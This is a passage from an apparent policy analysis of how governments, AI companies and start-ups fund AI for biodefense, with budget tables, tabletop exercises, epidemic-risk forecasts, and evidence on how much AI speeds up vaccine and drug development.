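|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefense | 10 | 10 | 327 |
| Health care readiness and recovery | 305 | 307 | 30 |
| Program management and operations | – | – | 290 |

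About $105 million of BARDA's cut is salaries and expenses that would move to the new management line, so its programs would lose roughly $290 million. The big increase for "pandemic preparedness and biodefense" would mostly pay for making and storing drug ingredients in the United States, which could save lives if a pandemic interrupted imports but has little to do with AI. The request would also end the main grants that prepare hospitals for emergencies, worth $240 million a year.

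Congress may well refuse. For 2026 the administration had asked for $750 million for the stockpile, and Congress gave it $1 billion.

ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget*, published in July 2026, estimates that the health agencies need $66.9 billion for countermeasures between fiscal 2025 and 2029. Of this, $53.5 billion falls in the last three years, when flat budgets would provide only $20 billion, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The estimate is the agencies' professional judgment of what they could use, without regard to competing priorities, and ASPR says it is not a budget request.

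The agencies put BARDA's need for 2027, including BioShield and pandemic influenza, at $13.7 billion. The president's request for the same three lines is about $1.8 billion once the transferred salaries are added back, or roughly an eighth as much. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in countermeasure supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the larger plan is not a coherent strategy and that agencies would face hard choices if Congress provided less. After a catastrophic outbreak, though, officials in a hurry would probably start from a list like the agencies'.

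BARDA plans to invest in AI that speeds up countermeasure development and in AI-enabled diagnostic tools, as part of a $22.5 billion portfolio for products and technologies that could work against many threats. The portfolio also covers vaccine platforms, sequencing and factories, and the published figures don't show how much would go to AI. The agencies' actual appropriation for countermeasure work in fiscal 2025 was $6.7 billion. The AI share of that is also unknown, so AI spending could be rising even as the overall budget shrinks.

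In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense, but it attached no dollar figure. Some of its proposals would produce dual-use tools, such as AI that discovers countermeasures. Much of the rest would make misuse harder to commit or easier to trace, by testing models before release, watermarking AI-designed sequences, and monitoring DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. The commission also wants governments to assemble datasets, test facilities and experts before a crisis. Part of a large AI biodefense budget could therefore go to controlling risks that the rest creates.

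### The military takes a larger part

In September 2026 NIH agreed to send some of its money through the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Under the U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* with NIH, the military office for nuclear, chemical and biological defense will award NIH-funded contracts and grants for drugs, diagnostics and protective equipment. NIH makes the final decisions about products for civilians, and the military office makes them for products for soldiers. NIH will also give the military access to data and new products from its civilian research.

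The amounts depend on later orders. NIH must place an order and transfer the money before the military awards a contract, and either side can leave with 180 days' notice. The agreement allows NIH to fund contracts through the military, but it is not evidence that any money has been spent. The tasks it lists do not include AI, though the office is supposed to develop new technology for detection and threat assessment.

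The channel could still matter a great deal after an outbreak, because the Pentagon is used to signing large contracts quickly. NIAID once warned that security agencies would get the biodefense money if it did not, and it is now paying the military to run projects. It has also lost experienced managers. Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders* reports that the administration offered senior NIAID staff posts elsewhere in NIH, in some cases at a much smaller institute. Military programs publish less but would bring more contractors into sensitive work, so the arrangement could either reduce or increase spillover.

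The 2026 Army Biodefense Strategy aims to prepare soldiers to fight and win amid biological threats by 2035 (Tucker, 2026, *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it*). In the strategy's foreword, Dan Driscoll, then the Army secretary, warned that AI and biotechnology were "dramatically lowering the barrier" to engineering biological weapons.

In *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats*, Vincent (2026) reports that officials told reporters in October that the main use of AI would be to find outbreaks early. Software would combine medical, environmental, logistics and intelligence data, and a person would check the results. A tool for noticing unusual illness at a base would help an attacker far less than one for designing proteins. Alison Tamasi, one of the officials, acknowledged that advances in AI for medicine are dual-use and said the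 strategy had no offensive side. Vincent does not give a budget for the strategy.

The Army's strategy and the British lab are good evidence that fear of an AI-enabled attack can get governments to act without a catastrophe, though fear is probably not the only motive. The Treasury presented its AI package partly as support for British industry, and AI companies that warn about biological weapons have an interest in being seen to help. The fear has also not yet been strong enough to protect the larger budgets. American biodefense spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025, according to an analysis by the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

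### OpenAI's free model

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research. It reasons about molecules, proteins and genes better than the company's ordinary models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. At the end of May the company started Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers free use of the model and help launching their projects. Selected U.S. and allied government agencies can also get access, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

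The first partners include organizations that a government would almost certainly call on after an outbreak. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining whether the model can help its scientists choose better countermeasure candidates and connect computer simulations with laboratory results. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a defense research center, plans to build the model into a system for screening altered enzymes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccines, has access as part of its effort to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of a new threat. These are intentions, and OpenAI has not yet reported that the model sped up any countermeasure.

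The program is open to applicants worldwide and also supports work on epidemic forecasting and non-drug protective measures. Applicants must describe their security and access controls. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, the application page, also states that projects should be shared for the greatest public benefit and that applicants with a clear plan for doing so get priority. The company is restricting the model while encouraging wide release of what people make with it. Wide release is sensible for a study of school ventilation, but for a new viral dataset or a specialized design tool, it could undo much of the benefit of vetting the users.

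The company that owns Rosalind chooses who may use the model and limits what it will do, whereas the government set the terms in Operation Warp Speed. Anthropic has similar power over its own models. In August 2026 it loosened the biological restrictions on its most powerful model after private-sector researchers complained that the restrictions were too strict. A government could regulate these decisions, but an agency that depends on donated access is in a weak position to negotiate over them.

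AI companies would build their general models anyway, so an emergency government program would probably add more in areas with less private investment, such as laboratory data on dangerous pathogens, high-containment space and people trained to work there. The extra danger from public money may therefore come more from those purchases than from the general models, which get most of the attention.

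### Start-ups without a dependable customer

Investors have also begun to fund biodefense companies. Valthos, which raised $30 million in 2025, makes software to help governments identify biological threats and update countermeasures against them. Its chief executive, Kathleen McMahon, used to work at Palantir, a data-analysis company that grew by selling to American security agencies. She wants to sell to both governments and businesses in a similar way. Red Queen Bio raised $15 million to design treatments against threats that AI might help create. OpenAI, which supplies models to biodefense projects, led that investment and also backed Valthos, so it now owns part of two companies that may sell their products to governments.

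The sums are small, and it is not clear who will buy the products. A treatment for a disease that does not exist has no patients, so the natural customer is a government preparing for an attack. In the United States, the main buyers would be BARDA, Project BioShield and the military. The president has proposed cutting the first two. Congress often restores such money, but a small company cannot easily hire scientists on the expectation that it will. In May 2026 the Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), which represents countermeasure companies, responded to the president's budget request by calling for sustained federal investment.

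BARDA can pay for a drug's development and first purchase, after which the stockpile is supposed to keep buying it. Government planners acknowledge in their multiyear budget that the stockpile's funding has not kept pace. They warn that products without a commercial market may disappear, along with the public money already invested in them. A start-up could therefore do everything asked of it and still lose its only customer. The stockpile is due to take over as many as thirteen products by fiscal 2029, and it must replace those it keeps when they expire.

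Selling to businesses avoids only some of this uncertainty. Aclid, which raised about $4 million, sells software that synthetic DNA companies use to screen orders. The large suppliers already screen, but smaller ones have less reason to pay for it unless a rule requires it or their customers insist. American officials have been slow to revise the policy meant to create that pressure. Valthos and Red Queen Bio could instead sell to ordinary drug companies, but they would then compete with many richer firms that have no interest in biodefense.

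Venture investors can accept these odds because they expect most of their companies to fail and a few to earn enormous returns. A deliberate attack could increase government funding, as the anthrax letters did, and firms with a working product and government contacts would be the first to receive it. Palantir built its government business during the surge in security spending after 2001. The financial case for a biodefense start-up therefore depends heavily on the kind of disaster it hopes to prevent, and the company has to survive until one occurs.

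Biodefense spending after a disaster might not go to the most useful technology. Emergent BioSolutions, the maker of the licensed anthrax vaccine, was the clearest commercial winner when American biodefense spending expanded after 2001. Congressional investigators wrote in 2021 that the vaccine had taken up nearly half of the national stockpile's budget for a decade. Governments tend to buy protection against whatever has just hurt them, so after the next outbreak, a company with a vaccine against that pathogen might do much better than one with AI software for finding the next pathogen.

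## Simulated crises and expert forecasts

RAND ran ten simulated crises in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic. The 119 officials and specialists who took part named better biological surveillance and early warning as the country's most urgent need. Other researchers have asked forecasters how likely people are to cause a large epidemic, with and without more capable AI. No published survey seems to have asked forecasters what governments would buy after such an epidemic.

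### RAND's Viral Uplift exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the ten exercises, which belong to a RAND series about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The participants were senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. According to RAND, participants in the series play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis. They work out what has happened, discuss the options their imaginary staffs present, and recommend a course of action to the president.

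In the Viral Uplift scenario, the pandemic is already spreading while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. This race probably explains why participants proposed not only surveillance but also monitoring the spread of weapons capabilities and doing more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Although the outbreak was an accident, they responded much as a government might to an attack. Spending after a real outbreak may therefore depend less on its origin than on whether officials expect an attack to follow.

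Some participants wanted to reduce the threat by restricting AI models, while others thought it more useful to pursue the specific people and governments trying to make weapons. Restrictions also slow legitimate scientists, and they come too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Pursuing attackers works only if intelligence agencies know who they are.

The recommendations also depended on whether participants saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. Watching existing weapons programs makes sense if AI mainly strengthens them, but the case for restricting the models is stronger if AI is expected to create new attackers. Participants also had to judge when a threat justified escalation and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

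Shenk and colleagues list no new spending on AI-driven countermeasures among their main results. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), a short, less reliable digest of the RAND report, adds that participants consistently favored expanded medical countermeasures and public-private partnerships, and that containing advanced AI looked infeasible. It gives no budget and does not mention AI designing the countermeasures. If a real government bought surveillance first, its early spending would probably add little to attackers' capabilities, because surveillance is among the least dual-use defenses.

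### The Munich tabletop exercise

In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise for 14 senior leaders and experts that simulated a deliberate biological attack. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes the scenario, in which an extremist group uses AI tools to engineer a virus and releases it in the fictional country of Ankovia. When the exercise opens, about 55,000 people have fallen ill and 821 have died. Four weeks later, almost 10,000 are dead, and AI is speeding up work on a vaccine. Vaccine distribution begins a year after that, by which time the virus has killed more than 60 million people.

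The participants then acted as an international commission and judged six ways to prevent the misuse of biological design tools. They rated managed access highest, calling it moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if governments and developers set it up properly. They also liked incentives, and suggested that funding agencies require grant recipients to comply with biosecurity norms. A biodefense program could adopt that rule from the start. Most saw value in tools that screen their own output, but one participant said current versions "aren't very good". Several warned that codes of conduct could become "security theater", and the group divided sharply over punishments.

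Controls on training data got the least support, largely because so much biological data is already public. Most participants wanted to reject the controls or explore them only in very limited contexts. But they hardly discussed privately held data or data not yet produced, so their vote is weak evidence against restricting the new viral datasets that a crash program would create.

The requests for money are the report's own, and it notes that the participants may not share its recommendations. It calls for governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for research on guardrails, possibly through grants, tax credits and advance commitments to buy successful products. It also calls for more countries to set up AI safety institutes that work on biology. It urges research institutions and drug companies to use AI to develop vaccines and treatments faster, but proposes no new fund for this.

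One participant gave a reason to expect some benefit from such a fund. AI could help terrorists most with attacking because they usually lack expertise, but it could help governments most with defense because those that want biological weapons can often make them already. Both the number of possible attackers and the quality of defenses would then grow, but it is unclear from this argument which would grow faster.

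After an earlier simulation, FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, recommended that countries safely and securely "democratize" the development, manufacture and ownership of biotechnologies and medical countermeasures. Poorer countries would probably get vaccines sooner, but tight control would be hard because the equipment and the people trained to use it would be in more places. FP Analytics also recommended biosafety standards that could guide decisions about what research to fund and publish.

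### What the exercises leave out

The organizers of an exercise decide in advance much of what participants react to. In the model behind the Munich exercise, vaccination starts on day 400 regardless of what the participants recommend. That is no faster than the first COVID-19 vaccines, even though AI speeds up development in the scenario. If a vaccine had arrived on day 100, the participants might have talked more about paying for countermeasures and less about guardrails.

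The organizers also choose who takes part. Two of the 14 people in Munich came from Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA, and one was a former president of NTI. None was a serving legislator or budget official. RAND's participants included senior officials, but they played members of a security committee, who would naturally think of intelligence before hospital grants.

Neither group had a real budget to divide, so unlike Congress, they did not have to take money from anything else when they asked for surveillance. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal of its exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises are better evidence of which options officials would discuss than of what they would fund.

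### How likely is a human-caused epidemic?

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get better predictions from experts, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The respondents estimated the "annual risk of a human-caused epidemic (causing >100,000 deaths) in 2028". They then estimated it again, assuming that language models, the AI behind chatbots, had reached particular capabilities by early 2026 and that companies and governments had adopted particular safeguards.

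The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent. The figure rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert's estimate was 1.25 percent. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass their restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

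The fall from 1.25 to 0.4 percent supports the view that the danger depends heavily on who gets access. But the safeguards in the question were demanding, including mandatory screening in the major economies and keeping the most advanced models proprietary, which would rule out open-weight releases.

AI matched the virologists by April 2025, although most respondents had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the survey would then put the risk for 2028 at about 1.5 percent. However, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, again found a median of 0.3 percent. It asked 30 generalist "superforecasters", 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were different, so the comparison is not exact.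 Still, people may raise their estimates more for a hypothetical test result than for a real one, perhaps because a test seems less important once AI has passed it.

Parry and colleagues repeated their survey after a laboratory trial found that language models gave novices no statistically significant help. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2 percent. When respondents imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median rose to 0.7 percent.

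The median respondent expected 27 percent of novices with access to language models to complete the trial's three main tasks, but about 5 percent did. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 percent. Experts had greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, although they had also greatly underestimated how soon it would master a written virology test. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it did not measure how much today's models would help.

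Individual answers also varied widely around the medians. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the narrower risk of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. He multiplied estimates of how many people have the skills, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. The resulting risk was 0.15 percent a year, rising to 1.0 percent if AI enabled another tenth of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers plan. That increase would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 percent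 for the two cases. Righetti's own 90 percent range for the higher figure runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for giving a precise risk.

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gave one of the highest estimates. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 was "something like 1% to 2%". He advised listeners to average many experts' views instead of relying on his, and said that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had arrived at a similar number. But their 1.5 percent was for 2028 and assumed more capable AI, while their baseline was 0.3 percent. Moulange's estimate is even higher by comparison because it covers only pandemics to which AI contributes. No such pandemic was known by early December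 2026, but a year without one is almost equally likely whether the true risk is 0.2 percent or 2 percent.

All of these estimates leave out natural outbreaks, and the surveys' threshold of 100,000 deaths is less than a tenth of COVID-19's toll in the United States alone. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked about a much worse event, an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster put the chance at 0.8 percent and the median biorisk expert at 3 percent. Their estimates for human extinction from an engineered pathogen differed by a larger factor, at 0.01 percent and 1 percent. An epidemic several times deadlier than COVID-19 would kill more than 100,000 people but less than a tenth of humanity, so none of these figures gives its probability.

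### The missing forecast

Forecasters could also estimate whether the money would come and how much would go to AI. They have already answered detailed questions about public budgets. *Superforecasting Global Health Spending* (2025), for example, asked how American funding for HIV and malaria programs in fiscal 2026 would compare with fiscal 2024. A question about spending after an outbreak could read as follows.

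> Suppose an epidemic beginning between 2027 and 2031 kills at least 30 million people worldwide within two years of its first confirmed case, according to the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths. In the first three full fiscal years after the toll reaches 30 million, how much in total, in 2026 dollars, will US federal agencies commit to biological foundation models, biological design tools, automated laboratories, and the datasets and computing for them? The total covers only signed contracts and grants whose stated purposes include defense against epidemics or biological attacks.

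The death threshold is about twice the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Three independent analysts could each total the signed awards in public records, and the median would be the answer. Counting signed awards leaves out plans that Congress never funds, and counting them over three years would show whether the spending outlasted the emergency. Forecasters should give separate answers for a natural, an accidental and a deliberate outbreak. Public records omit classified programs, so the total after an attack would be a minimum.

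The outbreak will probably not happen by 2031, in which case nobody could score the answers. The same forecasters should therefore also predict this spending for fiscal 2028 if there is no outbreak. Analysts could check that prediction within a few years and use it as the baseline for measuring how much an outbreak adds.

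## Experiments and timelines: how much AI speeds up medical countermeasures

If governments spent heavily on AI after an outbreak, the public benefit would depend on how much sooner people got a working vaccine or drug. Protecting a population from a new pathogen takes eight steps: detecting the outbreak, designing a countermeasure, laboratory testing, animal testing, human trials, regulatory authorization, manufacturing and delivery. AI has sped up design a great deal, along with some laboratory work, but in 2020 the other steps took nearly all the time.

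### The COVID-19 vaccine in 342 days

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. Moderna and its partners at NIH settled on their vaccine's design two days later. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that the design work took 36 hours. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the vaccine on December 18, 340 days after the design was settled. Some of the work overlapped, so the periods below run from one milestone to the next.

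| Step | Period in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | January 11 – January 13 | 2 |
| Making the first batch for trials | January 13 – February 7 | 25 |
| Checking the batch, testing in animals, preparing the first trial | February 7 – March 16 | 38 |
| Early human trials for safety and dose | March 16 – July 27 | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first efficacy result | July 27 – November 16 | 112 |
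| Final data and regulatory review | November 16 – December 18 | 32 |
| **Total** | | **342** |

Instant design would have moved the authorization up by two days, to December 16. That would have mattered when more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19, but it was less than 1 percent of the total time. Even if AI had also made the first batch and finished the animal work overnight, the remaining steps would have taken 277 days.

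Moderna could work so quickly because scientists had already spent years on the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS. They knew which protein to target and how to hold it in a useful shape. An unfamiliar virus would take longer, so AI could save correspondingly more time.

Drugs also take longer to design than mRNA vaccines. Pfizer's chemists first made the active ingredient of Paxlovid, the company's COVID-19 pill, in July 2020, even though they could build on an earlier compound against SARS. That was roughly a quarter of the way from the publication of the virus's sequence to the pill's authorization in December 2021. Better design tools might have saved much of those months.

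An authorized vaccine protects people only after they receive it. Half of American adults were fully vaccinated by May 25, 2021, 500 days after the viral sequence was published.

### The 100 Days Mission

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), the vaccine funder that is now using OpenAI's biology model, wants vaccines to be ready much faster. Its 100 Days Mission aims for safe, effective and accessible vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The 100 days begin only after someone has detected and characterized the threat, as CEPI's director of strategy points out in *From pandemic to preparedness* (Lucera, 2026).

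Counting from the release of the virus's genetic sequence, Moderna would have had to finish 242 days sooner to meet the 100-day target. The first volunteer got a dose on day 65, so without a faster start, the human trials and review would have had to take 35 days instead of 277. But volunteers in the large trial got two doses four weeks apart, and the main analysis counted only infections that began at least two weeks after the second dose. No volunteer could contribute to the result until six weeks after the first dose, so the same process could not have met the target even with perfect management.

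CEPI aims to do much of the work before an outbreak. Its deputy chief executive, Aurélia Nguyen, told Kelland in *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* that the goal depends on having vaccine designs for whole families of viruses ready, along with trial networks, manufacturing processes and regulatory pathways. It also depends on vaccine platforms, which are technologies such as mRNA that let the maker keep the delivery system and change only the part that matches the virus. Regulators who know a platform well may accept proof of a good immune response without waiting to count infections.

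This has worked once on roughly the required schedule. CEPI notes that Moderna's vaccine for the omicron variant went from strain change to approval in nine weeks. But Moderna was updating a vaccine that millions of people had already received, against a virus that scientists knew very well.

A harder test began on May 17, 2026, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the 100 Days Mission, starts its clock on that date (*Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock*, 2026). On day 100, two vaccines designed for the virus were in their first human trials.

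The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus entered an efficacy trial, which tests whether a vaccine prevents disease, on November 30, day 197. By then the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). More than 100 armed groups operate in the region, so a trial in a peaceful country might have started sooner. But vaccine makers missed the target by a wide margin even though they began with more than a decade of research on related viruses.

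### Detection

The mission's timeline doesn't include the time before anyone notices an outbreak, which can be long. CEPI estimates that about three months passed between the first case and the first report to the World Health Organization in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. The delay was about a month for COVID-19 and less than two weeks for Bundibugyo.

It is hard to give AI much credit for this improvement. Automated systems that scan news and health reports picked up the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 30 and 31, 2019, but the human editors of ProMED, an outbreak mailing list, sent a warning at about the same time. Software also can't find a virus in a patient's blood if the local clinic has no test for it, and in the Bundibugyo outbreak, IPPS described a critical gap in detection involving GeneXpert, a widely used testing machine.

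### What AI has done for design

Designing a vaccine mostly means choosing an antigen, the part that the immune system learns to recognize. CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* reports that researchers needed three months to design a stable antigen for Lassa virus, an arenavirus. With the data and models from that work, they needed only three weeks for Junín, another arenavirus. They now have designs for 15 arenaviruses, and Tim Endy, who leads the program, says they could design an antigen for a new one in days or hours.

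We cannot tell from this how much of the gain came from AI and how much came from knowing the family better, and Endy's "days or hours" is a prediction. Still, the arenavirus work suggests that AI may be most useful between outbreaks, when scientists can prepare designs for viruses before they become urgent. Similarly, CEPI's researchers have designed H5N1 bird flu antigens to match mutations that a human pandemic strain might have. Chan and colleagues report that a separate group used a protein model to design more stable versions of an H5N1 surface protein and confirmed the result in the laboratory.

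Designs also fail less often than they used to. According to Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), about one in a thousand designs for proteins that attach to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half worked in 2025. The best results on easy targets probably inflate the average, but a team that once had to make thousands of candidates may now need only a few dozen.

Antibodies have been harder for AI to design than simpler binding proteins because the loops that bind the target are flexible, but two results from 2025 show progress.

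- At Stanford, a team of language-model agents that its makers called the Virtual Lab planned a project to update nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against new coronavirus variants. The agents chose the software and proposed 92 altered versions of four known nanobodies. Human researchers made and tested them, and two bound better to recent variants while still binding to the original virus.
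- Chai Discovery, an American company, asked its model for entirely new antibodies against 52 targets and tested no more than 20 designs for each. About 16 percent of the designs bound, and the company found at least one that worked for half of the targets.

These hit rates are impressive, but binding is an early test. An antibody can attach to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells, and one that does stop it may still be hard to manufacture or unsafe to inject.

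The Stanford project addressed viral mutations that let a virus escape antibody drugs, an expensive problem during COVID-19. American regulators authorized Eli Lilly's first COVID-19 antibody in November 2020. Five months later, they withdrew permission to use it alone because the virus had changed enough to escape it. A company that could foresee such changes might choose a better antibody at the start.

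In 2023, researchers at Harvard and Oxford made some progress on predicting viral mutations with a model called EVEscape. Trained only on sequences from before the pandemic, it predicted the coronavirus's later mutations about as accurately as large laboratory experiments did. More general models are not necessarily better at the task. When researchers retrained the DNA model Evo 2 on viruses that infect people, it had only modest success at identifying coronavirus variants that evade immunity, according to Chan and colleagues.

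Escape prediction could prevent months of wasted production, but it doesn't speed up approval of the replacement. It is also one of the more dual-use defensive abilities.

### An AI-designed vaccine in people

In June 2026, researchers published the first human trial of a vaccine whose active ingredient came entirely from computer simulations, according to the University of Cambridge. The Cambridge team and its spin-out company, DIOSynVax, wanted a single vaccine against the sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. They used machine learning to design an antigen with features common to the whole group, including bat viruses that have never infected people. Thirty-nine healthy volunteers aged 18 to 50 received it as DNA, which a needle-free device pushed through the skin in a fine jet of liquid.

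The vaccine was safe, and volunteers produced antibodies that recognized several of the viruses. But the response was "modest but variable", according to pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine*, and the researchers did not find "broad or robust neutralising activity", meaning that the antibodies did not reliably block the viruses they attached to.

The trial found much less than Jonathan Heeney, who led the research, claimed when he said his team had "converted vaccine development from being reactive to being future proof". Neil Mabbott, an immunologist at the University of Edinburgh, wrote in an analysis republished as allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) that nobody yet knows how long any protection lasts and that a universal vaccine is still a few years away.

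The antigen may be better than these results suggest. The volunteers had already received COVID-19 vaccines, which makes a new response harder to see, and DNA vaccines have often produced weaker responses in people than in animals. *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2* reports that in guinea pigs the same antigen produced antibodies that blocked both the SARS and COVID-19 viruses. But after three doses, an ordinary antigen from the COVID-19 virus gave a stronger response to that virus, so the broader antigen may be weaker against any one target. A larger trial is due to follow.

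The first volunteer was due to receive the vaccine on December 14, 2021, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge coronavirus vaccine enters clinical trial* (2021). The results of this small first trial appeared four and a half years later. There was no emergency to speed it up, and several COVID-19 vaccines already existed. But a vaccine meant to be ready before the next pandemic will usually have to go through trials without that urgency too.

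### A laboratory run by GPT-5

Even with better design software, someone still has to make and test the candidates. In Gavi's article *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?*, Heeney said his team might turn its best 10 to 20 antigens into genes, test each in the laboratory and take three to six further. An automated laboratory could test far more candidates.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes the best-documented example so far, in which Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston. The task was to find a cheaper way of making protein without living cells. Scientists do this by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-open bacteria and other ingredients, and the mixture makes the protein that the DNA encodes. The team used a harmless fluorescent protein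 that laboratories often choose for such tests.

GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and software checked that the robots could make them. The robots ran the reactions and returned the measurements, which GPT-5 interpreted before planning the next round. In six months the system tested 29,527 mixtures, or about 160 a day. The best one cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the best published recipe ($698), and produced 27 percent more protein.

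People still did a good deal of the work. Ginkgo's staff prepared the ingredients, loaded the machines, fixed solutions that the robots handled badly and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. One jump in performance came after the researchers improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, gave GPT-5 internet access and showed it the paper containing the earlier record. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from GPT-5, or how well human scientists would have done with the same robots.

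*GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of biology is the need for repeated rounds of design and testing, and that automated laboratories remove it. This is plausible for antibodies and antiviral drugs, which often need many rounds, but it doesn't apply to Moderna's vaccine, because the company chose one design and kept it.

The experiment made no countermeasure, and each reaction was smaller than a drop of water. But scientists use cell-free mixtures to make antibodies for early testing, so a cheaper recipe could fairly directly help countermeasure development.

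### Animals, volunteers and regulators

*Work underway on vaccines, antivirals against rare Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (Moran, 2026) reports that researchers in the United States and Britain had begun testing a new vaccine in animals less than two weeks after officials declared the outbreak. Few facilities could do the animal tests, which caused delays while CEPI found new partners. Laboratories also lost time arranging to move useful blood samples from survivors of earlier outbreaks across borders. CEPI recommends negotiating agreements for sharing samples in advance, which costs little and requires no AI.

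Human trials are harder to shorten because some of the waiting is biological. To measure a vaccine's efficacy, researchers must wait for enough volunteers to fall ill to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. In Moderna's first result, 95 volunteers had caught COVID-19, of whom 90 had received the placebo and five the vaccine. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was roughly 1 − 5/90, or 94 percent.

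The wait for such a result depends on how quickly unvaccinated volunteers become infected. If a share *r* of *N* people in the placebo group falls ill each week, it takes about 90/(*rN*) weeks to see 90 cases. With 15,000 people and an infection rate of 0.1 percent a week, that is six weeks, plus the time the doses need to take effect. Halving the infection rate doubles the wait. A vaccine trial can even fail because other measures have brought the outbreak under control.

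A better protein model changes neither number, but AI can help elsewhere in a trial. Johnson & Johnson used computer forecasts of where infections would rise to choose sites for its COVID-19 vaccine trial, which is a way to raise *r*. *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* (Wairimu, 2026) reports that CEPI and PATH, a global health nonprofit, began assessing in late 2025 whether AI could speed up the writing of trial protocols. Such paperwork can delay a trial by weeks, so speeding it up might save more time than faster antigen design.

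Money can increase *N* and pay for trial staff to be ready in advance. In August 2026 CEPI warned that without more funding, the larger Bundibugyo trials could start late. African and international health agencies had received $333.2 million of the $518 million they had requested for the whole response. The large trial began in October with an existing Ebola vaccine, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026), and the first vaccine made specifically for Bundibugyo was added about five weeks later.

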